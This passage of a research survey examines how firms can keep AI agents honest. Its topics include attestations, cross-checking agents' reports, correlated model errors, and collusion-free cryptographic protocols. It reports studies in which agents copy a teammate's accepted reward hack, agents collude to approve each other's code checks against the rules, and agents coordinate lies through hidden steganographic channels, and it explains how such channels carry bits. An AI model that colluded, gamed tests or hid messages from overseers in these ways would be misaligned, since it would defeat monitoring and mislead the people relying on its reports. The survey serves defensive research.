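Errors also compound when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If a check at each step catches half of the errors, each step becomes 92.5% reliable and the chain about 79%.

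### Tests, attestations and reputation

Mittal proposes a *Trust Layer*, a set of records and checks on top of the existing protocols. Each agent would publish its success rate with the evidence behind it. Callers could test an agent on tasks with known answers, or rely on an *attestation*, a signed statement from an independent evaluator. Everyone could consult a record of past results.

Let $g$ be what a weak agent gains when others take it for a capable one. Passing the checks costs a capable agent $c_H$ and a weak one $c_H + c$. The weak agent has no reason to overclaim if $c_H + c > g$, and the capable agent is willing to take the tests if $c_H \le g$. When the tests cost a capable agent nothing, the condition becomes

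$$c > g,$$

meaning that the cost of sustaining an overclaim must exceed the gain from it. In the example above, the gain is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. This is Spence's condition applied to tests of ability. It assumes that agents want to look capable, so it gives no protection against sandbagging.

Reputation can supply part of the cost $c$. Suppose others discover an overclaim with probability $p$ in each period, and the agent values income in the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of income now. Mittal estimates the future income at risk as roughly

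$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,p\,g.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, this exceeds $g$ only if $p$ is above about 11%. With $\delta = 0.96$, a probability of 5% is enough. A track record, like the threat of exclusion, therefore does little to deter an agent that is about to leave.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' model to repeated dealings and distinguishes what an agent can do from what its operator permits. Besides income, an operator can offer more tools, computing power or autonomy later as a reward for honest reports, and withdraw them after a false one. Tian also finds that disclosing everything that monitoring reveals isn't always best, because disclosure can change how the agent behaves when nobody can observe its actions.

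An attestation is only as reliable as the evaluator who issues it, and an agent's owner might bribe the evaluator. Mittal proposes that evaluators publish the test, its settings and a full transcript in a permanent public log, so that anyone can repeat the evaluation. Evaluators could also post a deposit that they forfeit if a repeat exposes inflated results, and callers could compare each evaluator's predictions with their own experience. A caller that trusts no evaluator can run its own tests, at greater expense. Mittal concedes that these measures don't catch an evaluator that chooses favorable tests, and that bribery can still pay until callers have seen enough results. If nobody can reproduce the test, the caller has to trust the evaluator.

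A provider can also replace the model behind an agent, which makes old evidence misleading. Mittal proposes letting evidence expire after a set time and requiring new tests whenever the version changes. But a provider that overclaims may not announce the change, so callers would still need surprise tests.

Track records also become less reliable when an agent can return under a new name, and fake identities can vouch for one another. Mittal accepts that there may be no solution within the protocol when agents can discard their identities or nobody can check their work. A deposit holds up better than a reputation here, because an agent that abandons its name still loses the money.

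Mittal's analysis includes no measurements of real agents. In a small simulation, overclaiming collapses once $c$ exceeds $g$, but the simulation uses invented success rates and costs and no language models. It illustrates the argument but gives no estimate of how costly tests would have to be in practice.

### Checkable reasoning between agents

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested language models in a system of checkable claims. Two GPT-4.1 agents played a trader, who proposes a trade, and a risk manager, who approves or rejects it. The trader attached a short explanation and up to four claims in fixed fields, such as whether the trade is a hedge or a speculation and whether its risk is within the limit. The risk manager audited the claims with probability $q$. Bańka and Chudziak call the situation an *Explanatory Equilibrium* when such partly checkable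 reasoning remains useful even though checks are limited and writing takes resources.

Let $V$ be the trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved, $L$ its loss when an audit exposes a false claim, and $p$ the overall probability of exposure. If true and false claims cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when

$$p\,(V + L) \ge V.$$

The experiment focused on trades that complied with the limits but came within 8% of them. With structured claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of these trades at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 per trade with claims and 0.13 without. Each setting covered 1,000 trades.

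The size of this difference partly reflects the rules. The risk manager had to reject borderline trades that came without checkable claims, so trades without claims were bound to be approved less often. The approval rate was above 96% even when the audit rate was zero, so audits can't explain it. Bańka and Chudziak didn't test ordinary free-text explanations, so it's unclear how much the fixed fields contributed beyond the information in them.

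The evidence that audits deterred lying is even weaker. The table compares the condition above with the results at an audit rate of 30%, where the probability of exposure is at most 30%.

| Gain $V$ | Loss $L$ | Exposure needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Only the last row meets the condition, yet bad approvals were rare in all three rows. When each audit checked one randomly chosen claim, no audit exposed anything, and bad approvals were still only 0.6%. Bańka and Chudziak attribute these low rates to the threat of random checks. But GPT-4.1 may have filled in most fields truthfully even without that threat. The advisers in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment similarly revealed far more than their incentives required. Testing whether audits have a deterrent effect would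 require training traders on these payoffs, with and without audits.

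## Comparing the reports of several agents

Audits and certificates work only where somebody has access to the facts. Where nobody does, a firm can still ask two agents the same question and compare their answers. Each agent may then reveal what it would hide if asked alone, because it has to consider what the other will write.

On its own, the agent that earns 1 for every signed contract gives the manager no information. Suppose the firm asks two such agents separately about each supplier, and the manager signs only if both write "on time". If a supplier is late and one agent admits it, the other gains nothing by lying, since the manager won't sign anyway. Honest reporting by both agents is therefore an equilibrium, but a weak one, because an agent loses nothing by lying if its partner is honest and earns 1 by lying if its partner lies too.

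### Two agents with the same question

The same reasoning applies when agents report an amount. Suppose two agents both want 12 more days of slack than the manager wants to give, and the manager believes the lower of the two delays they report. If the true delay is 30 days and one agent writes "30", the other changes nothing by writing more and gets less slack by writing less. Both can therefore report the exact delay, whereas one agent alone could say only whether it was under or over 26 days.

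Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, attributes this equilibrium to Krishna and Morgan and points out that it is open to collusion. If both agents write "42", both get exactly the slack they want, and neither gains by backing out. If one agent sees the other's answer before reporting, they don't need a hidden message, because the second can match the first's "42". Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium reveals every state when two agents report in sequence on a single quantity.

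Agents with opposite biases have less reason to collude, but the manager has trouble interpreting their contradictory reports. Suppose one agent wants 12 days more than the manager and the other wants 12 days fewer. The first writes "60" and the second writes "50", so either could be lying. To deter both lies, the manager must allow at most 36 days or at least 74, although neither report suggests such a delay. Battaglini showed that suitable responses exist whenever the two biases add up to no more than half the range of possible delays. These responses stop making sense if agents occasionally misread the facts, because the manager would then put the delay between 50 and 60 days, and a small exaggeration would benefit the agent who made it. Battaglini proved that, when agents report on a single quantity, even a tiny chance of such errors rules out truthful reporting by both.

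### Different questions for different agents

The problem changes when the state has two parts. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two senders can then typically reveal everything, however large their conflict with the receiver.

Suppose two shipments, A and B, are 30 and 20 days late. One agent wants 10 extra days of slack for both, and the other wants 10 extra days for A and 10 fewer for B. The manager asks the first agent only for the difference between the delays and the second only for their total. From the answers, 10 and 50, the manager can work out both delays.

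If the first agent claimed a difference of 12, the manager would allow 31 and 19 days. The agent wants 40 and 30, so its loss would rise from 10² + 10² = 200 to 9² + 11² = 202. It wants more slack for both shipments, but exaggerating the difference only moves slack from one to the other. The second agent gains nothing by distorting the total, for the same reason.

In general, let $b_i$ be agent $i$'s bias, now a pair of numbers, and let $p_i$ be a direction at right angles to it. If the agent's report can move the manager's action away from the truth only by some amount $t$ in direction $p_i$, the agent's loss is

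$$|t\,p_i - b_i|^2 = t^2|p_i|^2 + |b_i|^2,$$

which is smallest at $t = 0$. The size of the bias doesn't matter. The two directions must together cover every combination of delays, which they do unless the two biases lie on one line. The method therefore fails for two agents with identical scoring, and also for two agents with exactly opposite biases.

Both agents must know the delays, apart from rare errors, and everyone must know the directions of the biases. The argument also assumes that delays have no upper or lower limit. With limits, a false answer and a true one could together describe an impossible pair of delays, and the manager would again have to interpret a contradiction. If the agents report one after the other, full revelation still holds when their biases are at right angles, as in the example.

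Hidden messages do little damage here. Both agents would prefer 40 and 20 days of slack to the 30 and 20 they get. They could secretly agree that the first will report a difference of 20 and the second a total of 60, but if the first did so, the second would do better by reporting the true total of 50. Battaglini proved that, with squared losses, the agents have no better agreement that both would keep. A firm can remove this protection by scoring the two agents on their combined results, because both then have the same bias.

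### Agents that check each other

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) studies two experts who share the same goal, choose which tests to run, and report privately. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so contradictory reports prove that someone lied. The decision maker can't tell who, and therefore needs a response that hurts both experts whatever the test showed.

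In their example, one of two states has a 45% probability, and the experts choose a test whose result moves that probability to 30% or 60%. A lone expert would misreport either result. With two experts, if the reports contradict each other, the decision maker assumes 40% and takes a middling action. Whichever result the test gave, this leaves the experts worse off than honest reports would have. Atakan and colleagues proved that such a response always exists when the experts run the test that suits them best. But that test may not suit the decision maker. In the example, honest reporting would break down if the experts ran a test that revealed the state completely.

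Cross-verification requires agents that have the same information but decide separately what to report. If their information is unrelated, contradictions between their reports are not evidence of lying. If they can coordinate their reports, they can submit the same false result.

Agents that want opposite decisions have less reason to coordinate their reports. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) gives two such senders the same information and makes larger lies worse for the sender. In some equilibria the receiver always decides correctly, but these depend on implausible jumps in the receiver's beliefs. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, each sender reports the true state with some probability and otherwise misreports it, so the receiver learns the state only some of the time. The exception is in extreme cases, where both senders always tell the truth. A hidden message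 helps these senders only if one can compensate the other for a decision it did not want.

### What a hidden message adds to a lie

Suppose a firm asks two agents why a shipment is late, and ten false answers are plausible. Each agent gains 1 if both give the same false answer, loses 3 if their answers differ, and gets 0 if both are honest. If both lie without coordinating and choose at random, their answers match one time in ten, so lying is worth

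$$0.1 \cdot 1 - 0.9 \cdot 3 = -2.6.$$

If two agents can use a hidden message to agree on whether to lie and which answer to give, lying has an expected value of 1. Without one, if their lies match with probability $q$, the expected value is $4q - 3$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 75%. An agent that is also unsure whether its partner will lie needs $q$ to be even higher.

Agents can coordinate on some lies without exchanging messages. If a supplier is late, "on time" is the only false answer, so two agents that always write "on time" will always match. But their reports are then worthless, and a manager who notices this stops signing.

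Selective lying lasts longer because the manager can still gain by following the reports. If the two agents lie together about a fraction $f$ of late suppliers, following their reports earns the manager ½·2 − ½·f·4 = 1 − 2f per supplier, so it remains worthwhile up to $f = ½$. But the agents must lie about the same suppliers. If each picked half of the late ones at random, they would contradict each other on half of them. They could agree in advance on a rule that both can apply, such as lying only about late suppliers whose names begin with A to M. A hidden channel also lets them coordinate case by case, for instance by telling the truth about a supplier that an auditor has just visited.

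### How often AI models make the same mistake

Models can match by accident if they tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, compared with 13% by chance. On four-option questions, it was 60% across 71 models, compared with 33% by chance. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time when both were wrong.

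The table applies these rates to the example above. The last column gives the loss from a contradiction at which lying stops paying.

| How the false answers match | Match rate | Value of lying | Loss that deters lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among ten | 10% | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| Average pair, mostly ten options | 42% | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Average pair, four options | 60% | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Two related Llama models | 97% | 0.9 | 32 |
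| Hidden message | 100% | 1 | None is enough |

These rates are for honest mistakes, and models that chose to lie might pick other answers. Their answers could also match more often, since Aharon and colleagues found that models trying to coordinate often succeed.

The average also doesn't show that on some questions nearly every model chooses the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about the level expected by chance to 100%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on four-option questions, the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model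 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into a number of independent judges:

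$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. On one set of 1,000 language questions, the panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Better methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the judges' shared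 "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with people.

### Agents that copy their teammates

Agents may stop being independent once they see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to pass that test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used the model GPT-5.6-Luna.

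When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Part of this difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In a fairer comparison that kept this sentence throughout, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. When an AI reviewer had already judged the cheats, 34% of agents that saw one still cheated, although the reviewer had rejected all but one of them.

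Agents learned from the record both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it, so nobody had to send a hidden message. In one experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have missed the connection. Ten matching reports from such a team could all result from one agent's decision.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. An earlier study by Hu and others found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

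### Choosing reporters who won't lie together

Battaglini's result suggests choosing agents whose goals differ but are not exactly opposed. Direct rivals are also tempted to harm each other. In the simulated peer review in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), language-model reviewers may score a rival's paper two levels too low or give an ally's paper the top score. A false score has a 1% chance of being caught in an audit and punished with a two-round suspension, so the expected punishment is only 0.02 rounds.

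Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that mixing strong and weak models makes judges more independent than mixing models from different companies does. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on one of two datasets and more accurate on the other. Using models from different companies is still a natural way to reduce shared mistakes, and *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) warns that debaters cloned from one cooperative model may politely agree instead of debating.

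Agents of different origins can still develop a shared habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents approve or reject each other's code checks. The rules let an agent approve only after reading a complete log, but the logs never fit into the agents' 200-character messages. The rewards favored approval, and pairs learned to approve anyway. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each of 45 pairs. If the rewards had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule. If they continued, newcomers from a different model family and their partners began approving each other's checks within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The problem disappeared at once when Cahyono allowed messages long enough for agents to obey the rule. The agents then rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

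### Paying an agent to expose its partner

In the example with ten false answers, suppose the firm pays an agent $R$ for proving that its partner proposed a lie, and fines the partner 3. Joining the lie would earn the agent 1, so an agent that cares only about its own score exposes its partner if $R$ is above 1. The reward shouldn't exceed the fine of 3, or the two could stage a lie, have one expose the other and split the profit.

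No reward for exposing lies works if the agents share a score. Lying together earns them 2 in total, and exposing the lie earns them $R - 3$, so exposure is better only if $R$ is above 5. But with a reward that large, they would gain even more by inventing lies to expose.

Firms can't assume that agents will report each other without a reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behavior that spread through a swarm of agents and notes no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it. Those agents may have been inclined to cheat already. In Vaid's experiments, the researchers had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat, which reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning.

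### Asking for details, separately

Two agents' lies are less likely to match by chance when a question has many possible wrong answers. With $n$ equally likely false answers and a loss of $L$ for a contradiction, uncoordinated lying isn't worthwhile if $n > 1 + 1/L$. Two false answers are enough if the loss is 3, but a loss of 0.1 requires at least twelve. The manager could therefore ask for the cause of a delay, the date it began and who confirmed it, rather than only whether the shipment is late. The number of options overstates the protection, since a match rate of 42% is equivalent to random choice among only 2.4 answers.

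Detailed questions also lead honest agents to contradict each other. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their answers differ about 19% of the time, and each loses 0.57 on average to the penalty for contradictions. They could avoid this loss by secretly comparing notes before they report, so the penalty gives even honest agents a motive to use a hidden channel. If they do, the manager no longer gets an independent second opinion.

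Agents questioned separately, at the same time and without a shared record, can't match their answers on the spot, but this doesn't undo what they agreed or learned earlier. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Cahyono found that erasing both agents' memories ended their mutual approval in every pair, but erasing only part of them usually did not. A firm that wants independent answers may therefore have to use fresh agents for each comparison and give up the shared notes that make teams of agents productive.

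## Leaving no room for hidden messages

A firm can question two agents separately, but it can't cut a partner agent off from a scouting agent whose reports the partner needs. The firm can instead design the reports to leave little room for anything except their open content. Cryptographers have shown that this can work even where nobody could detect a hidden message, but their methods require conditions that language models rarely meet.

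### Where a hidden message can live

A sender can hide a message only in a choice that the open content leaves free. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) gives the example of a photographer in a censored country who sends out a picture of a middle-aged man. The hidden bit is 0 if the 30th hair from the left is white, and 1 otherwise. The censor sees only a man, and the photographer can choose either bit because many different pictures of men would be acceptable.

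Suppose sixteen wordings of "this supplier is good" are equally acceptable. The partner can learn at most which one the agent picked, so the wording carries at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ hidden bits. Bits from separate choices add up, so ten sentences with two acceptable versions each allow 1,024 combinations, or at most 10 bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound to language models at each step of writing.

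An agent choosing among sixteen wordings can hide at most four bits in a report. To stay undetectable, it must also use each wording as often as honest agents do. This limits the hidden message to the entropy of honest reports, which measures how unpredictable their wording is. If honest agents use one wording 85% of the time and each of the other fifteen 1% of the time, the entropy is only about 1.2 bits.

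The count has to include everything the partner can observe, such as the order of the sentences, the time the report arrives and the agent's other actions. If only one message fits each open statement and the partner sees nothing else, the scouting agent has no hidden channel and reports honestly. But if there is even a second way to word "good", the agent can use it to secretly tell the partner that a supplier is bad.

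### What a narrow format costs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list carries more, and free text has no limit. The paper's system enforces the chosen type with constrained decoding, which lets a model write only what fits the format.

A narrow format can also shut out information that honest readers need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely. If the agents may exchange only probabilities, each correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it has seen, so they learn nothing. If they exchange the connector types, they can tell whether the order matches. On 60 test cases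 of this kind, which also involved capacity and temperature, pooling probabilities gave 44 correct answers and sharing the underlying facts gave 60.

A designer can calculate this loss in advance. Let $Y$ be the answer and $H$ the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits. The format loses

$$H(Y \mid \text{messages}) - H(Y \mid \text{facts}).$$

In the connector example, the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer. The loss can also be zero. Chu and Shen found that probability reports preserved everything the joint prediction needed when three sensors made independent errors in judging the state of a machine. A one-word report also loses nothing for a client who only needs to know whether a supplier is good, but it would lose a great deal for a manager who must decide how many days of slack to allow.

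A short answer can be enough when an agent first asks a specific question. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 entries and another agent the code to look up. When the second agent sent the code first, the agents answered all 100 cases correctly. With the same limit on message length, they answered 74 correctly when the first agent had to send the table without knowing the code. A more compact way of writing the table removed this advantage.

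Structuring messages also has benefits unrelated to hidden signaling. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compared free text with messages built from fixed slots. The slots limited task-specific detail but reduced ambiguity. Improving the agents' instructions raised performance more when messages were more structured.

### Taking the choice of words away from the agent

Having several acceptable wordings for a message does no harm if the agent doesn't choose among them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows*, study how a choice among harmless messages can reveal private information. Suppose a personnel agent knows that an employee depends on a visa. It can send a bare routing notice or add a general reason, and neither version mentions the visa. If it sends the bare notice whenever a case is sensitive, the recipient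 can infer the sensitivity from the notice. In their experiments, a selector that picked the least revealing message for each case still raised an observer's accuracy in guessing the private fact by 22.5 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to have a separate program write the message. A policy lists the facts the message may include, and the program chooses the form using only public information, or public random numbers drawn before it reads any private data. If it can't meet the receiver's needs, it sends a fixed refusal. Xu and colleagues prove that such a message reveals nothing beyond the authorized facts. In 132 replayed exchanges between agents, they detected no extra leakage, and the program met all the receivers' requirements. Among cruder formats, a fixed level of abstraction failed 39% of the requirements and a bare receipt failed 68%.

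The guarantee depends on a trustworthy program and a sound policy. It also doesn't ensure that the authorized facts are true, so an agent can still lie in the "quality" field.

A customer can close Lampson's billing channel in a similar way. As Schroeder de Witt notes, the customer can draw up the bill and let the service's owner accept or reject it, so the program that handles the confidential data never chooses the amount.

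### Poker without secret signals

This problem is harder to solve in cryptographic protocols, because encryption needs random numbers and a player can hide a message in the numbers they choose. In secure multi-party computation, players exchange encrypted messages that together replace a trusted dealer. *Steganography and collusion in cryptographic protocols* (Lepinski, 2006) showed that all protocols existing at the time let dishonest players coordinate through such hidden messages. In poker, for example, two players who secretly share information about their hands have a large advantage.

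Lepinski and colleagues call a protocol *collusion-free* if dishonest players can achieve nothing with it that they couldn't achieve in an ideal game, where isolated players communicate only with an honest dealer. Dishonest players can still agree on a strategy beforehand, share information afterward and signal through their bets, but the protocol gives them no additional way to communicate.

Making every message public doesn't stop players from secretly sharing information. Suppose the simulated dealer gives player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Player 1 publicly guesses the color of the first card, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. In the ideal game, if player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card from that guess and is right half the time. In a protocol with only public messages, players 1 and 2 can agree in advance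 on all the random numbers they will use. Player 2 can then decrypt whatever player 1 can, including the color of the second card, so both always guess correctly.

Lepinski and colleagues solve this with sealed paper envelopes:

1. Before the deal, players put random strings for one another into envelopes. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone opens one.
2. Each player's secret keys depend on the strings in the envelopes. If at least one player is honest, no accomplice can predict another player's keys.
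3. During the game, all messages are public. The keys and earlier random choices leave exactly one acceptable message for each move, and the player proves that the message is the right one. If a player sends anything else, the others stop the game.

Players can still hide messages in the first step, but they have no cards to tell each other about yet. Once they have cards, they can freely choose only their move.

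This works for any finite game in which everyone sees every move, given a standard cryptographic assumption. In a game without a fixed end, accomplices could gradually reveal their keys through their moves. If some moves are private, the public messages must contain them in encrypted form, and an accomplice may learn more from those messages than the ideal game would reveal. Ordinary poker, where everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, therefore has a collusion-free protocol, but a variant that reveals only how many cards a player exchanges has none. The protocol also doesn't stop players from signaling by coughing, winking or timing their messages.

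### A mediator that adds randomness

Physical envelopes can't be used over a network. Even at a table, their markings or temperature could carry a signal, as Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) point out in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*. They had in mind the US Federal Communications Commission's auctions of radio spectrum, where bidders had used signals to divide up the rights at low prices.

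The solution adds randomness instead of removing it. All messages pass through a mediator. Suppose a player sends a *commitment*, which fixes a value without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. The mediator seals the commitment inside a second one, using its own random numbers, and passes that on, so the receiver never sees the sender's random choices. When the sender later reveals the value, the mediator forwards it and proves that it is the value the sender sealed.

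A dishonest mediator can carry secret messages between players, but the protocol still keeps honest players' data private and the result correct. The players therefore need to trust the mediator only to prevent collusion.

Players could still signal by choosing when to quit. In a protocol with 16 rounds, the choice of round conveys about four bits. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced the signal to one bit and extended the method to any joint computation. If a player quits, the mediator continues with a dummy message. The other players see only commitments, so they don't notice until the end, when they learn only that somebody quit.

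The mediator must be the players' only connection. Alwen, Katz and colleagues describe an Israeli health fund's auction that nearly met this condition. Insurance companies sat in separate rooms, staff searched them for phones, and an auctioneer carried bids from room to room. *Collusion-Preserving Computation Without a Mediator* (2022) calls both such extreme isolation and the use of physical envelopes arguably unrealistic.

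### Proofs with randomness fixed in advance

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) requires only an observer who reads the messages, with no envelopes or mediator. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a company's server could prove that an answer came from its classifier without revealing how the classifier works. Such proofs require random numbers, which malware on the server could use to smuggle out secrets.

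The method has three steps:

1. *Preparation.* Before the server knows what it will have to prove, it and the reader each publish one message that commits them to their random numbers.
2. *Proof.* The server proves the statement using those numbers. Because they are fixed, the statement and the server's secret data determine the whole exchange.
3. *Check.* The observer compares the exchange with the preparatory messages and rejects any departure.

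Security means that the server can't secretly convey even one bit to the reader. If the server receives a random bit after the preparation and tries to pass it on, the chance that the reader guesses the bit correctly and the observer accepts the exchange must be practically no better than one half. The observer also rejects proofs of false statements, even if the server and the reader work together, so the open claim stays reliable.

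At least one side must follow the rules during preparation, a condition that is met if the malware arrives later. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both sides cheat from the start, the guarantee is impossible except for problems that are easy to solve. The statement must also have only one secret that fits it, since the server could otherwise signal by choosing among several. A single use requires a strong form of one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Repeated use requires fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data.

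The statement must also be precise enough for a program to verify. "This is the classifier's output" qualifies, but "this supplier is good" does not, unless someone first defines "good" in terms of data that a program can check.

### What carries over to language models

Rinberg and colleagues fix a language model's randomness in a similar way. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one partly at random. A number called the seed determines the random picks. In their scenario, an attacker controls the server that runs the model and hides the model's weights, the numbers that define it, in answers to users. To prevent this, the provider records each answer's seed. A trusted server then reruns a random sample of answers and flags tokens that the model would not have produced.

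Reruns don't match the original output perfectly, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and its workload. In experiments, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently. For a model with 30 billion parameters, checking outputs against reruns left the attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity to send hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

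The same reduction would barely help the client in the supplier example. If 2% of tokens have two acceptable versions, a 1,000-token report can still hide about 20 bits, and the partner needs only one. The check also misses leaks that the model itself is meant to produce. If the scouting agent's model picks words to inform its partner, the trusted server picks the same words, so there is no mismatch to detect.

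The rules of the poker protocol determine the one valid message for each move, but no such rules exist for describing a supplier. Schroeder de Witt argues that trained agents generally have no complete specification of how they should behave, so nobody can certify that an agent isn't using its freedom to hide messages. A firm can still take some choices away from the model, but this has drawbacks.

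| Choice left to the agent | Design that restricts it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A separate program writes the text from fixed fields | Lost detail and explanation |
| Timing | The system releases reports at set times | Delay |
| Actions that the partner can see | A short list of permitted actions | Less flexibility |

A program that rewrites each report could act as the mediator, but it may preserve some of the hidden content or damage the open content. A cryptographic mediator can change a message's random part and leave its content intact because the protocol separates the two exactly, whereas ordinary language has no such separation. Schroeder de Witt cites an experiment in which simple paraphrasing made messages considerably less useful.

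### When a partial reduction is enough

Since language models will probably keep some freedom, a firm needs to know how much it has to remove. The scouting agent stays honest if its hidden message gets through at most half the time, which suggests that a partial reduction can be enough. Schroeder de Witt warns that one remaining bit can cause most of the harm. Both claims can be right because they concern agents with different payoffs.

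Let $g$ be what the agent gains, compared with honest reporting, if it tries a hidden message and succeeds. Let $\ell$ be what it loses if the message fails. If the message gets through with probability $r$, trying it doesn't pay when $rg \le (1-r)\ell$, or

$$r \le \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

| Situation | Gain $g$ | Loss $\ell$ | Highest safe reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting agent with 2 at stake in its partner's decision | 1 | 1 | 50% |
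| Scouting agent with 10 at stake | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Program that leaks a customer's secret | Any | 0 | 0% |

Unlike the scouting agent, the leaking program loses nothing if the owner misses its signal, so it tries every time. A less reliable channel makes each attempt less likely to succeed but doesn't stop the attempts. If each bill has a 10% chance of leaking the secret, the probability that it leaks within 20 bills is about 88%.

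Adding noise may also reduce a hidden signal's reliability less than it seems to. Suppose "good" has two acceptable wordings, and a rewriting program replaces the agent's choice with a random one in a share $s$ of reports. The random wording matches the agent's choice half the time, so the partner still reads the intended wording with probability $1 - s/2$. If the agent has $v$ at stake in its partner's decision and gains 1 by misleading the client, the highest safe reliability is $1 - 1/v$. The program must therefore randomize at least $2/v$ of the reports, which is all of them when $v = 2$ but only a fifth when $v = 10$. This assumes the agent can't tell in advance which reports the program will change.

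The outsider's loss matters too. If one leaked fact does 900 units of harm, even a 10% chance of a leak means an average loss of 90 units. Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends designing systems so that any hidden messages that get through can do only limited harm. One way is to withhold the most damaging facts from any program that doesn't need them.

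## Detecting hidden messages by their effect on decisions

A firm that can't remove all of its agents' freedom in wording can often look for hidden messages by testing what the partner agent does. A hidden message helps the scouting agent only if it changes the partner's actions, so these tests may reveal messages that a closer reading of the reports might miss.

### Why inspecting text requires innocent samples

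Any test of wording relies on a comparison with honest reports. Suppose a scouting agent starts 30% of its reports with the word "overall". This is suspicious only if honest agents do so at a very different rate. To set a threshold for raising an alarm, the firm also has to know how often honest reports would cross it.

An analyst who suspects that a photograph hides data can compare it with pictures taken by the same camera that contain no hidden data. There is no such independent standard for language models, because the model itself determines what its normal text looks like. Anwar and colleagues pointed out the circular problem that the analyst must know which texts are free of hidden messages before collecting a sample of them. Even a perfect sample would not help against hidden messages that are undetectable in the strict sense.

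### Usable information and the steganographic gap

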